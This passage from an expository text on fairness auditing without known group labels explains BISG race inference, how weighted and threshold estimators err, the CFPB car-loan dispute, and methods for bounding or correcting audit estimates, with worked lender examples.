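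One argument for training-only methods is that many organisations cannot use separate cutoffs, which require knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision and may count as disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues themselves say that training-only methods fit well with the *Ricci* ruling, as a way of designing a fair test in advance. But they add that if the features fully reveal the group, such a method can reproduce any rule that uses the group directly, so its legal advantage may be only formal.

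Blinding does not avoid the problem either. In the loan example, the blinded model overestimated the risk of A's members in South because most of their neighbours belonged to B. Averaging is less open to the objection because it is not designed to equalise outcomes. In the hiring example, it would give hair length no weight, because hair length does not help predict hiring once experience is taken into account.

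### Labels in development

Separate cutoffs and Feldman and colleagues' repair require knowing the group of every new applicant. The adjuster, erasure and averaging require this only for people in the training data. An organisation can drop features without group labels, but it can then only guess which features are proxies and cannot check whether dropping them has worked. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), which proposes another way of changing the features, lists the need to collect the sensitive attribute as a limitation because collecting it may infringe privacy.

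A sample with group labels may be enough to weaken proxy features, and the organisation can keep it away from the people and systems making decisions. If its applicants change, it will need new labels, because a correction that worked on the original sample may fail on new people. Without such a sample, an organisation may use inferred labels. Elazar and Goldberg did this for race, using labels that earlier researchers had predicted from each writer's location and words. A method trained on inferred labels hides whatever the inference captures, which may differ from actual group membership.

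## Auditing with an inferred group label

In the United States, auditors who lack group labels usually infer race from names and addresses. They can overestimate or underestimate the disparity, depending on how they use the inferred labels and how the audited organisation made its decisions.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

The standard method is BISG, which health researchers developed to study disparities in care. It starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname and updates it with the person's address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

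P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ_r′ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is a surname and g is an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the 2010 census, 23.1% of people named Smith were Black and 70.9% were White. Suppose a Smith lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 100,000 members of every other group. A Black American is then ten times as likely as anyone else to live there.

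| Group | Share of Smiths | Relative likelihood of the address | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.231 | 10 | 2.310 | 0.75 |
| White | 0.709 | 1 | 0.709 | 0.23 |
| All others | 0.060 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 3.079, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Adding the address changes the estimate of the person's race from probably White to probably Black.

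BIFSG adds the first name, f, by multiplying each product by P(f | r), the share of group r with that first name. If the person's first name is twice as common among Black people as in every other group, the probability that the person is Black rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

Both methods assume that surname, first name and address are independent within each racial group:

P(g | r, s) = P(g | r) and P(f | r, s, g) = P(f | r)

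This assumption fails for families, because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. Suppose ten Smiths live in the neighbourhood above and eight of them belong to one White family. At most two of the ten are Black, but BISG would still estimate 7.5.

Surnames also reveal less about Black Americans than about Hispanic or Asian Americans. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) attributes this largely to slavery, which left Black and White Americans with many of the same surnames. About 12% of Black Americans have one of the group's ten most common surnames, and of those ten, only Jackson belongs mostly to Black people (53%). Cheng and colleagues note that validation studies have also found lower accuracy for American Indians, Alaska Natives and women.

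The reference tables also have gaps. The census surname table lists only names shared by at least 100 people, which covers about 90% of the population. A widely used table of first names has 4,250 entries. Greenwald and colleagues looked in it for seven distinctively Black names, including Deshawn and Precious, and found only two. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, add that the census often undercounts minority groups. They describe BISG as accurate for the population as a whole but less reliable for people of a particular social or economic status. Machine learning can do better than BISG with the same inputs, as it did on the health records described earlier.

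### From probabilities to a disparity

Auditors commonly use one of two methods to estimate a disparity from these probabilities. The *threshold estimator* gives each person a single label and compares the groups as if the labels were true. The auditor can assign everyone to their most likely group, or set a cutoff such as 0.80 and leave out anyone whose probability is below it for every group.

The *weighted estimator* counts each person fractionally. The Smith in the example counts as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a White one. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed this estimator as an alternative to thresholds:

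estimated approval rate for group r = Σ_i p_i(r) · Y_i / Σ_i p_i(r)

Here p_i(r) is the probability that person i belongs to group r, and Y_i is 1 if the lender approved that person and 0 if it did not.

Two hypothetical lenders each have the 1,000 applicants from the earlier example. The auditor knows only where the applicants live. An applicant from South belongs to group B with probability 0.632 and an applicant from North with probability 0.097, so the threshold estimator labels everyone in South as B and everyone in North as A.

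| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval policy | 80% of A and 60% of B, in both areas | 80% in North and 60% in South, for both groups |
| Approval rate in North | 78.1% | 80% |
| Approval rate in South | 67.4% | 60% |
| True gap between A and B (points) | 20 | 12 |
| Threshold estimate (points) | 10.7 | 20 |
| Weighted estimate (points) | 6.4 | 12 |

Lender 1 approves 144 members of B and 112 members of A in South, or 256 of the 380 applicants there. In North, it approves 36 members of B and 448 members of A, or 484 of 620. The threshold estimate is the difference between the two areas' approval rates, 10.7 points. This estimate is too small because 140 members of A are labelled B and 60 members of B are labelled A.

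The weighted estimate of the gap for Lender 1 is even smaller. The estimated approval rate is (0.632 × 256 + 0.097 × 484) / 300, or 69.5%, for B and 75.9% for A. The gap of 6.4 points is 32% of the true 20 points. A blinded model reproduced the same 32% of the difference in default rates between groups, because it also relied only on area averages.

Lender 2 treats members of A and B from the same area alike. Its true gap is 12 points because 80% of B and 20% of A live in South, where it approves fewer people. The weighted estimate gives exactly this gap, but the threshold estimate overstates it by counting the whole difference between the areas as a difference between the groups.

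An auditor who has only the decisions and addresses cannot tell whether a lender treats the two groups differently within each area. A lender that treats them alike within each area could have the same approval rates as Lender 1, 67.4% in South and 78.1% in North. The true gap between the groups would then be 6.4 points instead of 20, and the weighted estimate would be correct.

### What determines the error

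Chen and colleagues worked out the error of the weighted estimator in a large sample, assuming that the inferred probabilities are correct:

error in the estimated rate for group r = −E[Cov(1_r, Y | Z)] / P(r)

Z stands for the proxies, and 1_r is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures how much membership and approval vary together among people with the same proxies. In an area where a share p of applicants belongs to B, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between B's approval rate and A's.

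For Lender 1, this difference is −0.20 in both areas, and the covariance averages −0.0285 over all applicants. Dividing by B's share of 0.30 and reversing the sign gives an error of +9.5 points, so the estimate for B is 69.5% instead of 60%. The same calculation for A gives an error of −4.1 points. Together, these errors make the gap 13.6 points too small.

The weighted estimate is therefore too low if members of the disadvantaged group do worse than other people with the same proxies, and too high if they do better, whatever the reason for the difference. For example, if members of B earn less than their neighbours from A, the estimate will be too low even for a lender that looks only at income.

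The error disappears if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy values, as they are for Lender 2. This always holds when a model makes the decisions and the auditor's proxies include all the model's inputs, because people with the same inputs get the same decision. But the auditor then needs the probability that a person with each combination of inputs belongs to each group, and census tables of names and addresses don't provide it.

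The threshold estimator has a second source of error, the difference in outcomes between areas. Suppose a lender's approval rate is 10 points lower for B than for A in each area, and 11.6 points lower in South than in North for each group. The true gap is 10 + 0.6 × 11.6, or about 17 points. The threshold estimate is 0.535 × 10 + 11.6, which is also about 17, but only because the two errors happen to cancel.

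The errors can also add up. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an advantaged group makes up 70% of a rich neighbourhood and 30% of a poor one. The lender approves 70% of this group in the rich neighbourhood and 20% in the poor one. Its approval rate for the disadvantaged group is 10 points higher in each neighbourhood, but 10 points lower overall, because most of that group lives in the poor neighbourhood. The threshold method estimates this overall gap at 46 points, and the weighted method would estimate it at 18.4, so both make the lender look much worse than it is.

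### Mortgages with known race

US mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, so researchers can compare the disparity estimated from inferred race with the true one. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data leave out surnames, so the researchers inferred race only from the racial mix of each census tract, a small area for which the census publishes figures.

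The weighted estimator understated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. This fits the formula, since most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

The threshold estimator overstated the same gaps, and more so at higher cutoffs. It left out 6.5% of applicants at a cutoff of 0.5 and 63% at 0.9. The Black applicants who remained lived in heavily Black tracts, where Black applicants had lower approval rates than elsewhere. Requiring more certainty about each person's race can therefore give an auditor a less representative sample and a worse estimate.

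Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cutoff is best. The error was smaller at the low cutoff partly because two errors offset each other. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the threshold estimate was too high at some cutoffs and too low at others. The test did not use BISG, but the researchers expect BISG with a cutoff to exaggerate disparities for largely the same reason, since it also relies on addresses.

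### Car insurance premiums in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They collected average monthly car insurance quotes for a standard driver with a 2017 Honda Accord and assigned each voter the average for their ZIP code, age group and sex. These are not the premiums the voters paid, so the study shows how an audit performs, not how insurers treat Black drivers.

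The researchers labelled each voter with the likeliest group and compared the average premiums with those of White voters:

| Group | Extra premium, reported race | Extra premium, inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 |

The same audit overstated the gap for Black voters and understated it for Hispanic and Asian voters. It still overstated the gap for Black voters when the researchers compared people of the same age group and sex ($3.26 instead of $2.55), and when they also adjusted for income, poverty and unemployment in each ZIP code ($2.27 instead of $1.74).

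Mislabelling alone would have made the gap for Black voters smaller. Among voters labelled Black, 73.9% were Black and 21.6% were White. Among voters labelled White, 10.7% were Black. To isolate the effect of this mixing, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race. The gap between the inferred groups was then only $1.71.

The real estimate was twice that because the labelling errors were related to premiums. BIFSG tended to assign people to whichever group was unusually common in their ZIP code, so Black voters were more likely to be labelled White in whiter areas, and White voters were more likely to be labelled Black in areas with many Black residents. For every 100 Black residents above the number predicted by the state's overall mix, the count of people labelled Black rose by about 22 relative to the true count. If premiums are higher in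 areas with many Black residents, these errors widen the estimated gap.

This is close to Lender 2, because voters of different races with the same ZIP code, age group and sex are always assigned the same premium. Chen and colleagues' formula implies that a weighted estimate should come closer to the true gap here, if the BIFSG probabilities are sound. An insurer that also priced on credit history or past claims could be more like Lender 1.

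Xin and colleagues report 73.9% as the "accuracy" for Black voters, but this figure is the label's precision, the share of voters labelled Black who are Black. The method labelled only 64.7% of Black voters correctly and 32.3% as White.

### A more accurate classifier can give a worse audit

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, used the Adult census data to test whether an audit should use whichever method predicts the group most accurately. They trained a model to predict high income and measured an equal opportunity gap of 11.5 points between men and women. They then estimated the gap again with several classifiers that inferred each person's sex.

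| Classifier for sex | Accuracy | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate classifier, which used only marital status, occupation and relationship to the householder, gave the estimate closest to the truth. The support vector machine was more accurate but nearly doubled the gap. These results show that a small gain in accuracy does not necessarily make an audit better. They do not show that a much worse classifier would do equally well, because all the accuracies are within two percentage points of one another.

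Awasthi and colleagues also prove that even the most accurate classifier possible can report the largest possible gap where none exists. Suppose a lender approves everyone in North and refuses everyone in South, and its 400 applicants are as follows:

| Area | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| South | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

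The lender approves half of the people in each group who would repay, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. The best guess from address alone is that people in North belong to A and people in South belong to B, which is right for 300 of the 400 people. But an auditor who uses these guesses as labels finds that the lender approves everyone labeled A who would repay and no one labeled B who would repay, a gap of 100 percentage points.

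The address reveals the group only among people who would default, but equal opportunity compares only people who would repay. A weighted estimate would also be wrong, at 50 points, if the auditor used the overall group probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, because the probability among people who would repay is 0.5 in both areas.

Accuracy alone does not determine how well a classifier estimates the gap between groups, even when labelling errors are unrelated to decisions. Suppose A and B are the same size among people who would repay, the true gap is 20 points, and a classifier labels 80% of these people correctly. If it mislabels 20% of each group, the estimated gap is 12 points. If it mislabels 40% of B and nobody in A, everyone labelled B belongs to B, and the estimated gap is 14.3 points. Awasthi and colleagues show that in some conditions the best classifier for an audit is the one whose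 error rates differ most between groups.

### The dispute over car loans

These errors matter most when a regulator uses inferred labels to penalise a company. In December 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Justice ordered the lender Ally to pay borrowers $80 million for discriminatory pricing of car loans. Chen and colleagues put the total penalty at $98 million. Regulators brought similar cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota in 2015 and 2016.

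The dispute was about dealer markups, the extra interest a car dealer can add to the lender's rate. Auto lenders generally may not require applicants to state their race, so the CFPB inferred it with BISG. A CFPB white paper (2014) explained the method and tested it on mortgage applicants. According to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021), the CFPB reported a high correlation between BISG and the race applicants reported.

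Auto lenders objected immediately. In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association, Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane could not reproduce the measure from the CFPB's published code, and they reported that BISG exaggerated disparities. In 2015, Republican staff of the House Committee on Financial Services called the CFPB's approach "junk science" in the title of a report.

The high correlation that the CFPB reported could not settle the argument, because the error in a measured disparity depends on how mistakes in the labels relate to prices. The industry funded the critical study, which is a reason for caution, but an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reached a similar conclusion. According to Xin and colleagues, the economist's analysis of mortgage data, *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018),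 also found that inferred race tended to overstate disparities.

BISG predicted reported race better than surname or address alone, and Zhang does not reject it. The article recommends assigning each person to the most likely group, which gave more accurate estimates of mortgage pricing gaps than the methods then in use.

The CFPB has not fully disclosed how it turned BISG probabilities into disparity estimates. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that Zhang assumed the CFPB had put the probabilities directly into a linear regression. This regression fits a line relating the outcome to the probability of belonging to a group. The estimated disparity is the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1.

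For Lender 1, the approval rate falls by 10.7 points as the probability of belonging to B rises from 0.097 to 0.632. Extending the line to the full range, from 0 to 1, gives 10.7 / 0.535 = 20 points, which is the true gap. For Lender 2, the same method gives 20 / 0.535 = 37.4 points, more than three times the true gap of 12. The regression attributes the whole difference between areas to race, then extrapolates to imaginary areas where everyone belongs to one group.

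If the CFPB used this method, its estimates could have been far too high if dealers in some areas charged everyone more. They could have been about right if dealers charged Black borrowers more than their White neighbours. Mortgage data cannot show which pattern applies to car loans, because dealers and mortgage lenders may set prices differently, so the best estimator for mortgages may not be the best for car loans.

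### Lenders who know how regulators infer race

In small-business lending, Greenwald and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction from the one the auto lenders alleged. They studied applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online loan marketplace. Lenders had not recorded race, so the researchers inferred it from applicants' LinkedIn photographs with a classifier and checked the results by hand.

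When race was inferred from photographs, the approval rate was 8.5% for non-Black applicants and 6.2% for Black applicants, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. When race was inferred with BISG, the rates were 8.3% and 7.0%, a gap of 1.3 points. The researchers calculate that BISG understated the gap by 43%.

A photograph may be a better guide to how a lender perceives a person, though it does not show how that person identifies. Greenwald and colleagues compared photographs and BISG with the self-reported race of borrowers in a federal loan programme. The correlation was 0.87 for photographs and at most 0.52 for BISG. But the Lendio sample is narrow, because the researchers could match only about 12,000 applicants to suitable LinkedIn profiles.

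For the comparison of approval rates, they used BISG to assign labels at random. An applicant with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of receiving that label. On average, this gives the same approval rates as the weighted estimator, so the low estimate is what Chen and colleagues' formula predicts if Black applicants do worse than others with the same BISG probability. The approval rates for each combination of labels are consistent with this:

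| Race from photograph | BISG label | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 5.6% |
| Black | Not Black | 6.7% |
| Not Black | Black | 8.7% |
| Not Black | Not Black | 8.5% |

BISG raised the apparent approval rate for Black applicants by including people who were not Black and had an approval rate of 8.7%. The Black applicants it left out had a rate of 6.7%. In the federal loan data, BISG was more likely to miss Black borrowers who had postgraduate degrees or lived in higher-income areas. An audit based on BISG would therefore give too little weight to how lenders treat better-educated Black applicants.

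The researchers also considered how lenders might respond to audits that infer applicants' race. A lender that wants to appear fair has an incentive to approve people whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black, whether or not they are, but little incentive to approve Black applicants whom BISG is likely to label White.

In the researchers' model of this behaviour, the true gap in approval rates without regulation is 4.4 percentage points. When a regulator requires equal approval rates for the groups inferred by BISG, the lender complies by approving 8.07% of each. But the true rates are 8.24% for non-Black applicants and 7.15% for Black applicants, so about a quarter of the original gap remains. Among people with the same BISG probability, the gap between Black and non-Black applicants does not shrink.

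Greenwald and colleagues say that the Lendio results are consistent with lenders responding in this way. The results are not strong evidence of it, because in the model BISG understates the gap even without regulation, giving 3.6 points instead of 4.4. The researchers could not observe how the same lenders would behave if no regulator used BISG. They did find that BISG tended to understate the gap more for banks than for online lenders, which may face less regulatory pressure. But the two kinds of lender also differ in their customers and in how they assess applications.

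## Correcting and bounding the audit's error

Estimates from audits that use inferred race can be too high or too low, as Xin and colleagues note, so an auditor can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction. The auditor has to add an assumption or collect more data to tell whether a lender treats the groups differently, like Lender 1, or the areas differently, like Lender 2.

### Bounds that need no assumption about decisions

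In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) treat the audit as a problem of combining two datasets. The lender's records contain decisions and proxies, and the census contains proxies and group membership, but nothing links a decision to a group. They prove that many different disparities fit the data equally well, however much data the auditor has, unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcome. The auditor can still calculate the smallest and largest disparities that fit both datasets.

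For Lender 2, this only requires counting. It approves 228 of the 380 applicants in South, where 240 people belong to B and 140 to A. If all 140 members of A received loans, only 88 loans went to B. At most, all 228 went to B. In North, Lender 2 approves 496 people and refuses 124. Only 60 people there belong to B, so it could have approved anywhere from none to all of them.

| | Fewest loans to B | Most loans to B |
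|---|---|---|
| South | 88 | 228 |
| North | 0 | 60 |
| Both areas | 88 | 288 |
| B's approval rate | 29% | 96% |
| A's approval rate | 91% | 62% |
| Gap between A and B (points) | +62 | −34 |

The true gap is 12 points, but the data fit anything from a large advantage for A to a large advantage for B. The same calculation for Lender 1 gives a range of −37 to +50 points. In general, if an area has n applicants, of whom n_B belong to B, and the lender approves k of them:

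max(0, k + n_B − n) ≤ approved members of B ≤ min(k, n_B)

Stronger proxies narrow the range because they divide applicants into cells where most people belong to the same group. Suppose the auditor of Lender 2 also knows each applicant's phone plan and shopping chain, and neither affects the decision within an area. The AUC of the proxies rises from 0.80 to 0.94. The range, now −10 to +35 points, is less than half as wide but still includes zero.

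Proxies that predict the decision also help narrow the range. For the earlier lender that refuses everyone in South and approves everyone in North, the range shrinks to a single value, the true gap of 60 points.

Kallus and colleagues tested the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap, but none ruled out a gap of zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the range. With income as the only proxy, they also assumed that the link between race and decisions changes only gradually with income. This narrowed the range enough to suggest that White applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate, but the size of any gap remained unclear.

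The bounds were more informative for 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. The researchers measured how often an algorithm recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. Variants of two genes were strong proxies because they help predict both race and the correct dose. With these variants alone, the bounds showed that the rate was lower for Asian patients than for others. With each patient's other medicines added, the bounds also showed that the rate was higher for Black patients than for non-Black patients. It remained unclear whether the rate was higher for White or Black patients.

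A range that excludes zero is strong evidence of a disparity because the range holds however the lender makes decisions. But the group shares must be accurate for the lender's own applicants, who may differ from the people in the census.

### A narrower range from the direction of two errors

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, narrow the range by making an assumption about the direction of two errors. They calculate both the weighted estimate and a *linear estimate*, which is the slope of a line relating the outcome to b, each person's inferred probability of belonging to B, as in the car loan dispute. In a large sample with accurate probabilities:

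weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Y is 1 for an unfavourable outcome, such as a refusal, and B is 1 for members of group B. The gap is B's rate of unfavourable outcomes minus everyone else's. The first covariance is positive if members of B do worse than other people with the same inferred probability. The second is positive if people with a higher inferred probability do worse than other members of their own group. If both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate too high, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the true gap still lies between them, but the linear estimate is the lower of the two.

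| | Weighted estimate | True gap | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 6.4 | 20 | 20 |
| Lender 2 | 12 | 12 | 37.4 |

The linear estimate is exact for Lender 1, because address makes no difference within a group, and the weighted estimate is exact for Lender 2. Most real lenders probably fall between these extremes.

Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't collect data on race. Their data covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and they used BIFSG to infer race from names and small census areas. They estimate that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for others, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. The overall audit rate was 0.54%.

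The gap was nearly as large among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low and middle earners, with Black claimants audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. In simulations, selecting claimants for wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black taxpayers, while selecting them for total unreported tax led to fewer audits of Black claimants than of others.

To check the direction of the two errors, the researchers matched North Carolina tax records to voter records that include race. Among people with similar inferred probabilities of being Black, Black taxpayers had higher audit rates. Within each racial group, audit rates rose with that probability. Both covariances were therefore positive, as the method requires. But only 47% of the records had a unique match, and voters in one state may differ from taxpayers elsewhere. In some checks, the researchers reweighted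 the matched sample to resemble the national population, but reweighting corrects only for differences they could observe.

The check is important because the method alone can't establish the direction of a disparity. The weighted estimate equals the linear estimate multiplied by the share passed on, which is 0.32 in the loan example. Both estimates therefore have the same sign, and the range between them includes zero only if both are zero.

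Suppose a third lender's approval rate is 10 points lower for B than for A in each area, but 10 points higher in South than in North for each group. The true gap is 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4 points in favour of A, but the weighted and linear estimates are 2.8 and 8.7 points in favour of B. Because the covariances have opposite signs, the true gap lies outside the range between the two estimates, and both favour the wrong group. For the tax data, Elzayn and colleagues could not tell from Kallus and colleagues' bounds which group had the higher audit rate. The conclusion that Black taxpayers faced more audits therefore relies on the evidence from North Carolina.

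The formulas also require calibrated probabilities, meaning that 60% of the people assigned a probability of 0.6 belong to the group. BIFSG appeared to understate the probability of being Black among people claiming the tax credit, so Elzayn and colleagues also tried correcting its estimates with the matched records. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) warns that a ready-made race proxy may be poorly calibrated, and that the features used to infer race may affect the outcome directly. In its test on the Adult census data, the features used to infer race included occupation, which also affects income, the outcome.

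*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, by Elzayn, Black and colleagues, extends the method to other measures, including equal opportunity. It uses a small subset of people with known labels to check the signs. On voter and reoffending data, its ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

### Surnames as an instrument

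A stronger assumption can produce a single estimate. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. This makes surname an *instrument* for race, a variable that helps predict race but has no other link to the outcome.

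Suppose that there are two kinds of surname in South. Of the 210 people with the first kind, 90% belong to B, compared with 30% of the 170 people with the second kind. Lender 1 approves 62% of the first set of people and 74% of the second. If surnames matter only because they reveal the group:

62 = 0.9 × B's rate + 0.1 × A's rate

74 = 0.3 × B's rate + 0.7 × A's rate

The only solution is 60% for B and 80% for A, which are the true rates. Lender 2 approves 60% of people with each kind of surname, so the same calculation correctly gives a rate of 60% for both groups in South. An auditor can therefore tell the two lenders apart using surnames, but not using addresses.

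Real data have thousands of surnames, so there are far more equations than unknown rates. An ordinary regression can then produce impossible rates, such as −5%. McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. One version also uses information from other areas to improve estimates where few members of a group live.

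The researchers tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among White voters.

| Method | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Weighted | 24.1 |
| Threshold | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE | 48.5 |
| Reported race | 54.6 |

In a test on party registration, BIRDiE reduced the weighted estimator's error by 80%, from 30.5 points to 6.1. More precise addresses made little further difference. But this test is favourable to BIRDiE, because voters choose their own party and no decision-maker reacts to their names.

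The method can fail if decision-makers react to names. Suppose a lender ignores group membership but dislikes the first kind of surname, and approves 62% of everyone in South who has it and 74% of everyone else there. These rates match Lender 1's, so BIRDiE would again report a 20-point gap in South. The true gap would be 7.7 points, and a weighted estimate based on both surname and address would get it right.

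The auditor can't tell from the data which assumption is correct, so they have to know how the organisation makes decisions. McCartan and colleagues' assumption is more plausible if managers review anonymous applications than if they see names.

Broad racial categories can also cause errors. In US census data, "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese and Vietnamese origin. If outcomes differ between these groups, surnames predict outcomes even within the category. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames by more specific origin and repeating the estimate. A large change would suggest that the broad categories are distorting the estimate, but a stable estimate would not rule out discrimination against particular names.

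### Three weak proxies

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) estimates a proxy's error rates without any true labels. It takes three proxies that each guess everyone's group, and uses how often they agree to calculate how often they are wrong.

The address, phone plan and shopping chain in the loan example can serve as the three proxies. Of the 1,000 applicants, about 159 have all three features that point to B, 182 have two, 298 have one and 361 have none. If the features are independent within each group, equally accurate and better than chance, these counts fit only one explanation, in which B has 300 members and each feature is present in 80% of B and 20% of A. Without the assumption that the features are better than chance, the counts would fit equally well with the groups' names swapped.

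The auditor can then repeat the calculation separately for approved and refused applicants. If Lender 1's decisions depend only on group, this gives 180 members of B among the 740 people it approves and 120 among the 260 it refuses. B's approval rate is therefore 60%, which is correct.

The method requires proxies that are better than chance and whose predictions are independent and equally accurate within each group. If the auditor instead used address, local branch and nearest school, and all three depended entirely on the area, they would agree about every applicant. The method would then estimate their accuracy as 100% and assign all 380 people in South to B.

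In Zhu and colleagues' test on the COMPAS reoffending data, the three proxies predicted race from names and were right about 69% of the time on average. Using these predictions directly gave errors in demographic parity of 41% to 51% of the true disparity, depending on the model under audit. The weighted estimator's errors were 58% to 67%. Their correction reduced the error to 11% to 31% when they used the same error rates for all decisions. Estimating error rates separately for each decision gave higher errors, 15% to 45%, possibly because the name-based proxies were not independent.

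They also tested the method on photographs of celebrities, with sex as the group. They created weak proxies by adding random noise, which ensured that the proxies met the independence requirement. When the proxies were right only 58% of the time, the correction reduced the error from 78% to 9% or 20%, depending on the version. When they were right 82% of the time, using them directly gave an error of only 7%. One version of the correction reduced this to 5%, but the other raised it to 21%.

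Zhu and colleagues prefer weak proxies partly because they reveal less about individuals. They suggest using chi-squared tests as a rough check of whether the proxies are independent. But any useful proxies for the same group are related across the whole population, so an auditor needs some true labels to check whether they are independent within each group.

### Counting groups instead of labelling people

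A disparity depends only on how many members of each group an organisation approves and refuses, so an auditor doesn't need to know which group each person belongs to. *Quantification* methods estimate these group totals directly. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite 2023 work by Fabris and colleagues that uses quantification to estimate how common an outcome is in each racial group.

A simple form of quantification adjusts the share of people labelled B for the classifier's known error rates:

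share in B = (share labelled B − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The address labels 80% of B correctly and mislabels 20% of A. Of the 740 people Lender 1 approves, 34.6% live in South, so the estimated share of B among them is (34.6 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 24.3%, or 180 people. The same formula finds 120 members of B among the 260 people Lender 1 refuses, so the estimated gap is correct.

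For Lender 2, the formula gives a gap of 37.4 points, the same as the linear estimate, but the true gap is 12 points. The formula is wrong because the address-based classifier's error rates differ between approved and refused people. It correctly labels 75% of the members of B whom the lender approves, but 89% of those the lender refuses. The formula would give the true gap if it used separate error rates for each decision. To measure these rates, the auditor needs a sample with both group labels and decisions.

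Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use such samples to adapt BISG to a particular setting. Their first method, cBISG, replaces each area's census figures with separate racial shares for each outcome, such as approval or refusal. It estimates these shares from labelled local records combined with census counts. The second, MICSG, trains a classifier to predict race from the BISG probability, the outcome and other features, such as income.

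Including the outcome helps because it is evidence of group membership. For Lender 1, probabilities based on address alone average 28% among approved applicants and 35% among refused applicants, while the true shares of B are 24% and 46%. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that their estimate of the disparity is correct in a large sample if the average probability matches the true share for each outcome, a condition they call *mean consistency*.

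The test of MICSG used about 1.46 million mortgage records from five US states, with 70% for training. MICSG's estimates were much closer to the true approval rates than estimates from census tracts alone, especially for Black and Hispanic applicants. But an organisation with group labels for a million of its own decisions could calculate the gap in approval rates between groups directly. The test doesn't show how well the method works with a small sample or with labels from another lender.

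### A small sample of true labels

The simplest remedy is to ask a random sample of applicants for their group and link the answers to the lender's decisions. The auditor can then compare approval rates directly, without assuming anything about how the lender decides. The auditor can also use the sample to check whether inferred probabilities are calibrated, whether a proxy's error rates differ between approved and refused applicants, and in which direction the weighted and linear estimates err.

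The main limit is sample size. If p is a group's approval rate and n is the number of its members in the sample, the 95% margin of error for the gap is approximately:

1.96 × √(p_A(1 − p_A) / n_A + p_B(1 − p_B) / n_B)

For a large lender with the same approval rates as Lender 1, the margins around the gap of 20 points are:

| People in the sample | Margin if B is 30% of applicants | Margin if B is 3% of applicants |
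|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±20 points | ±56 points |
| 400 | ±10 points | ±28 points |
| 1,600 | ±5 points | ±14 points |

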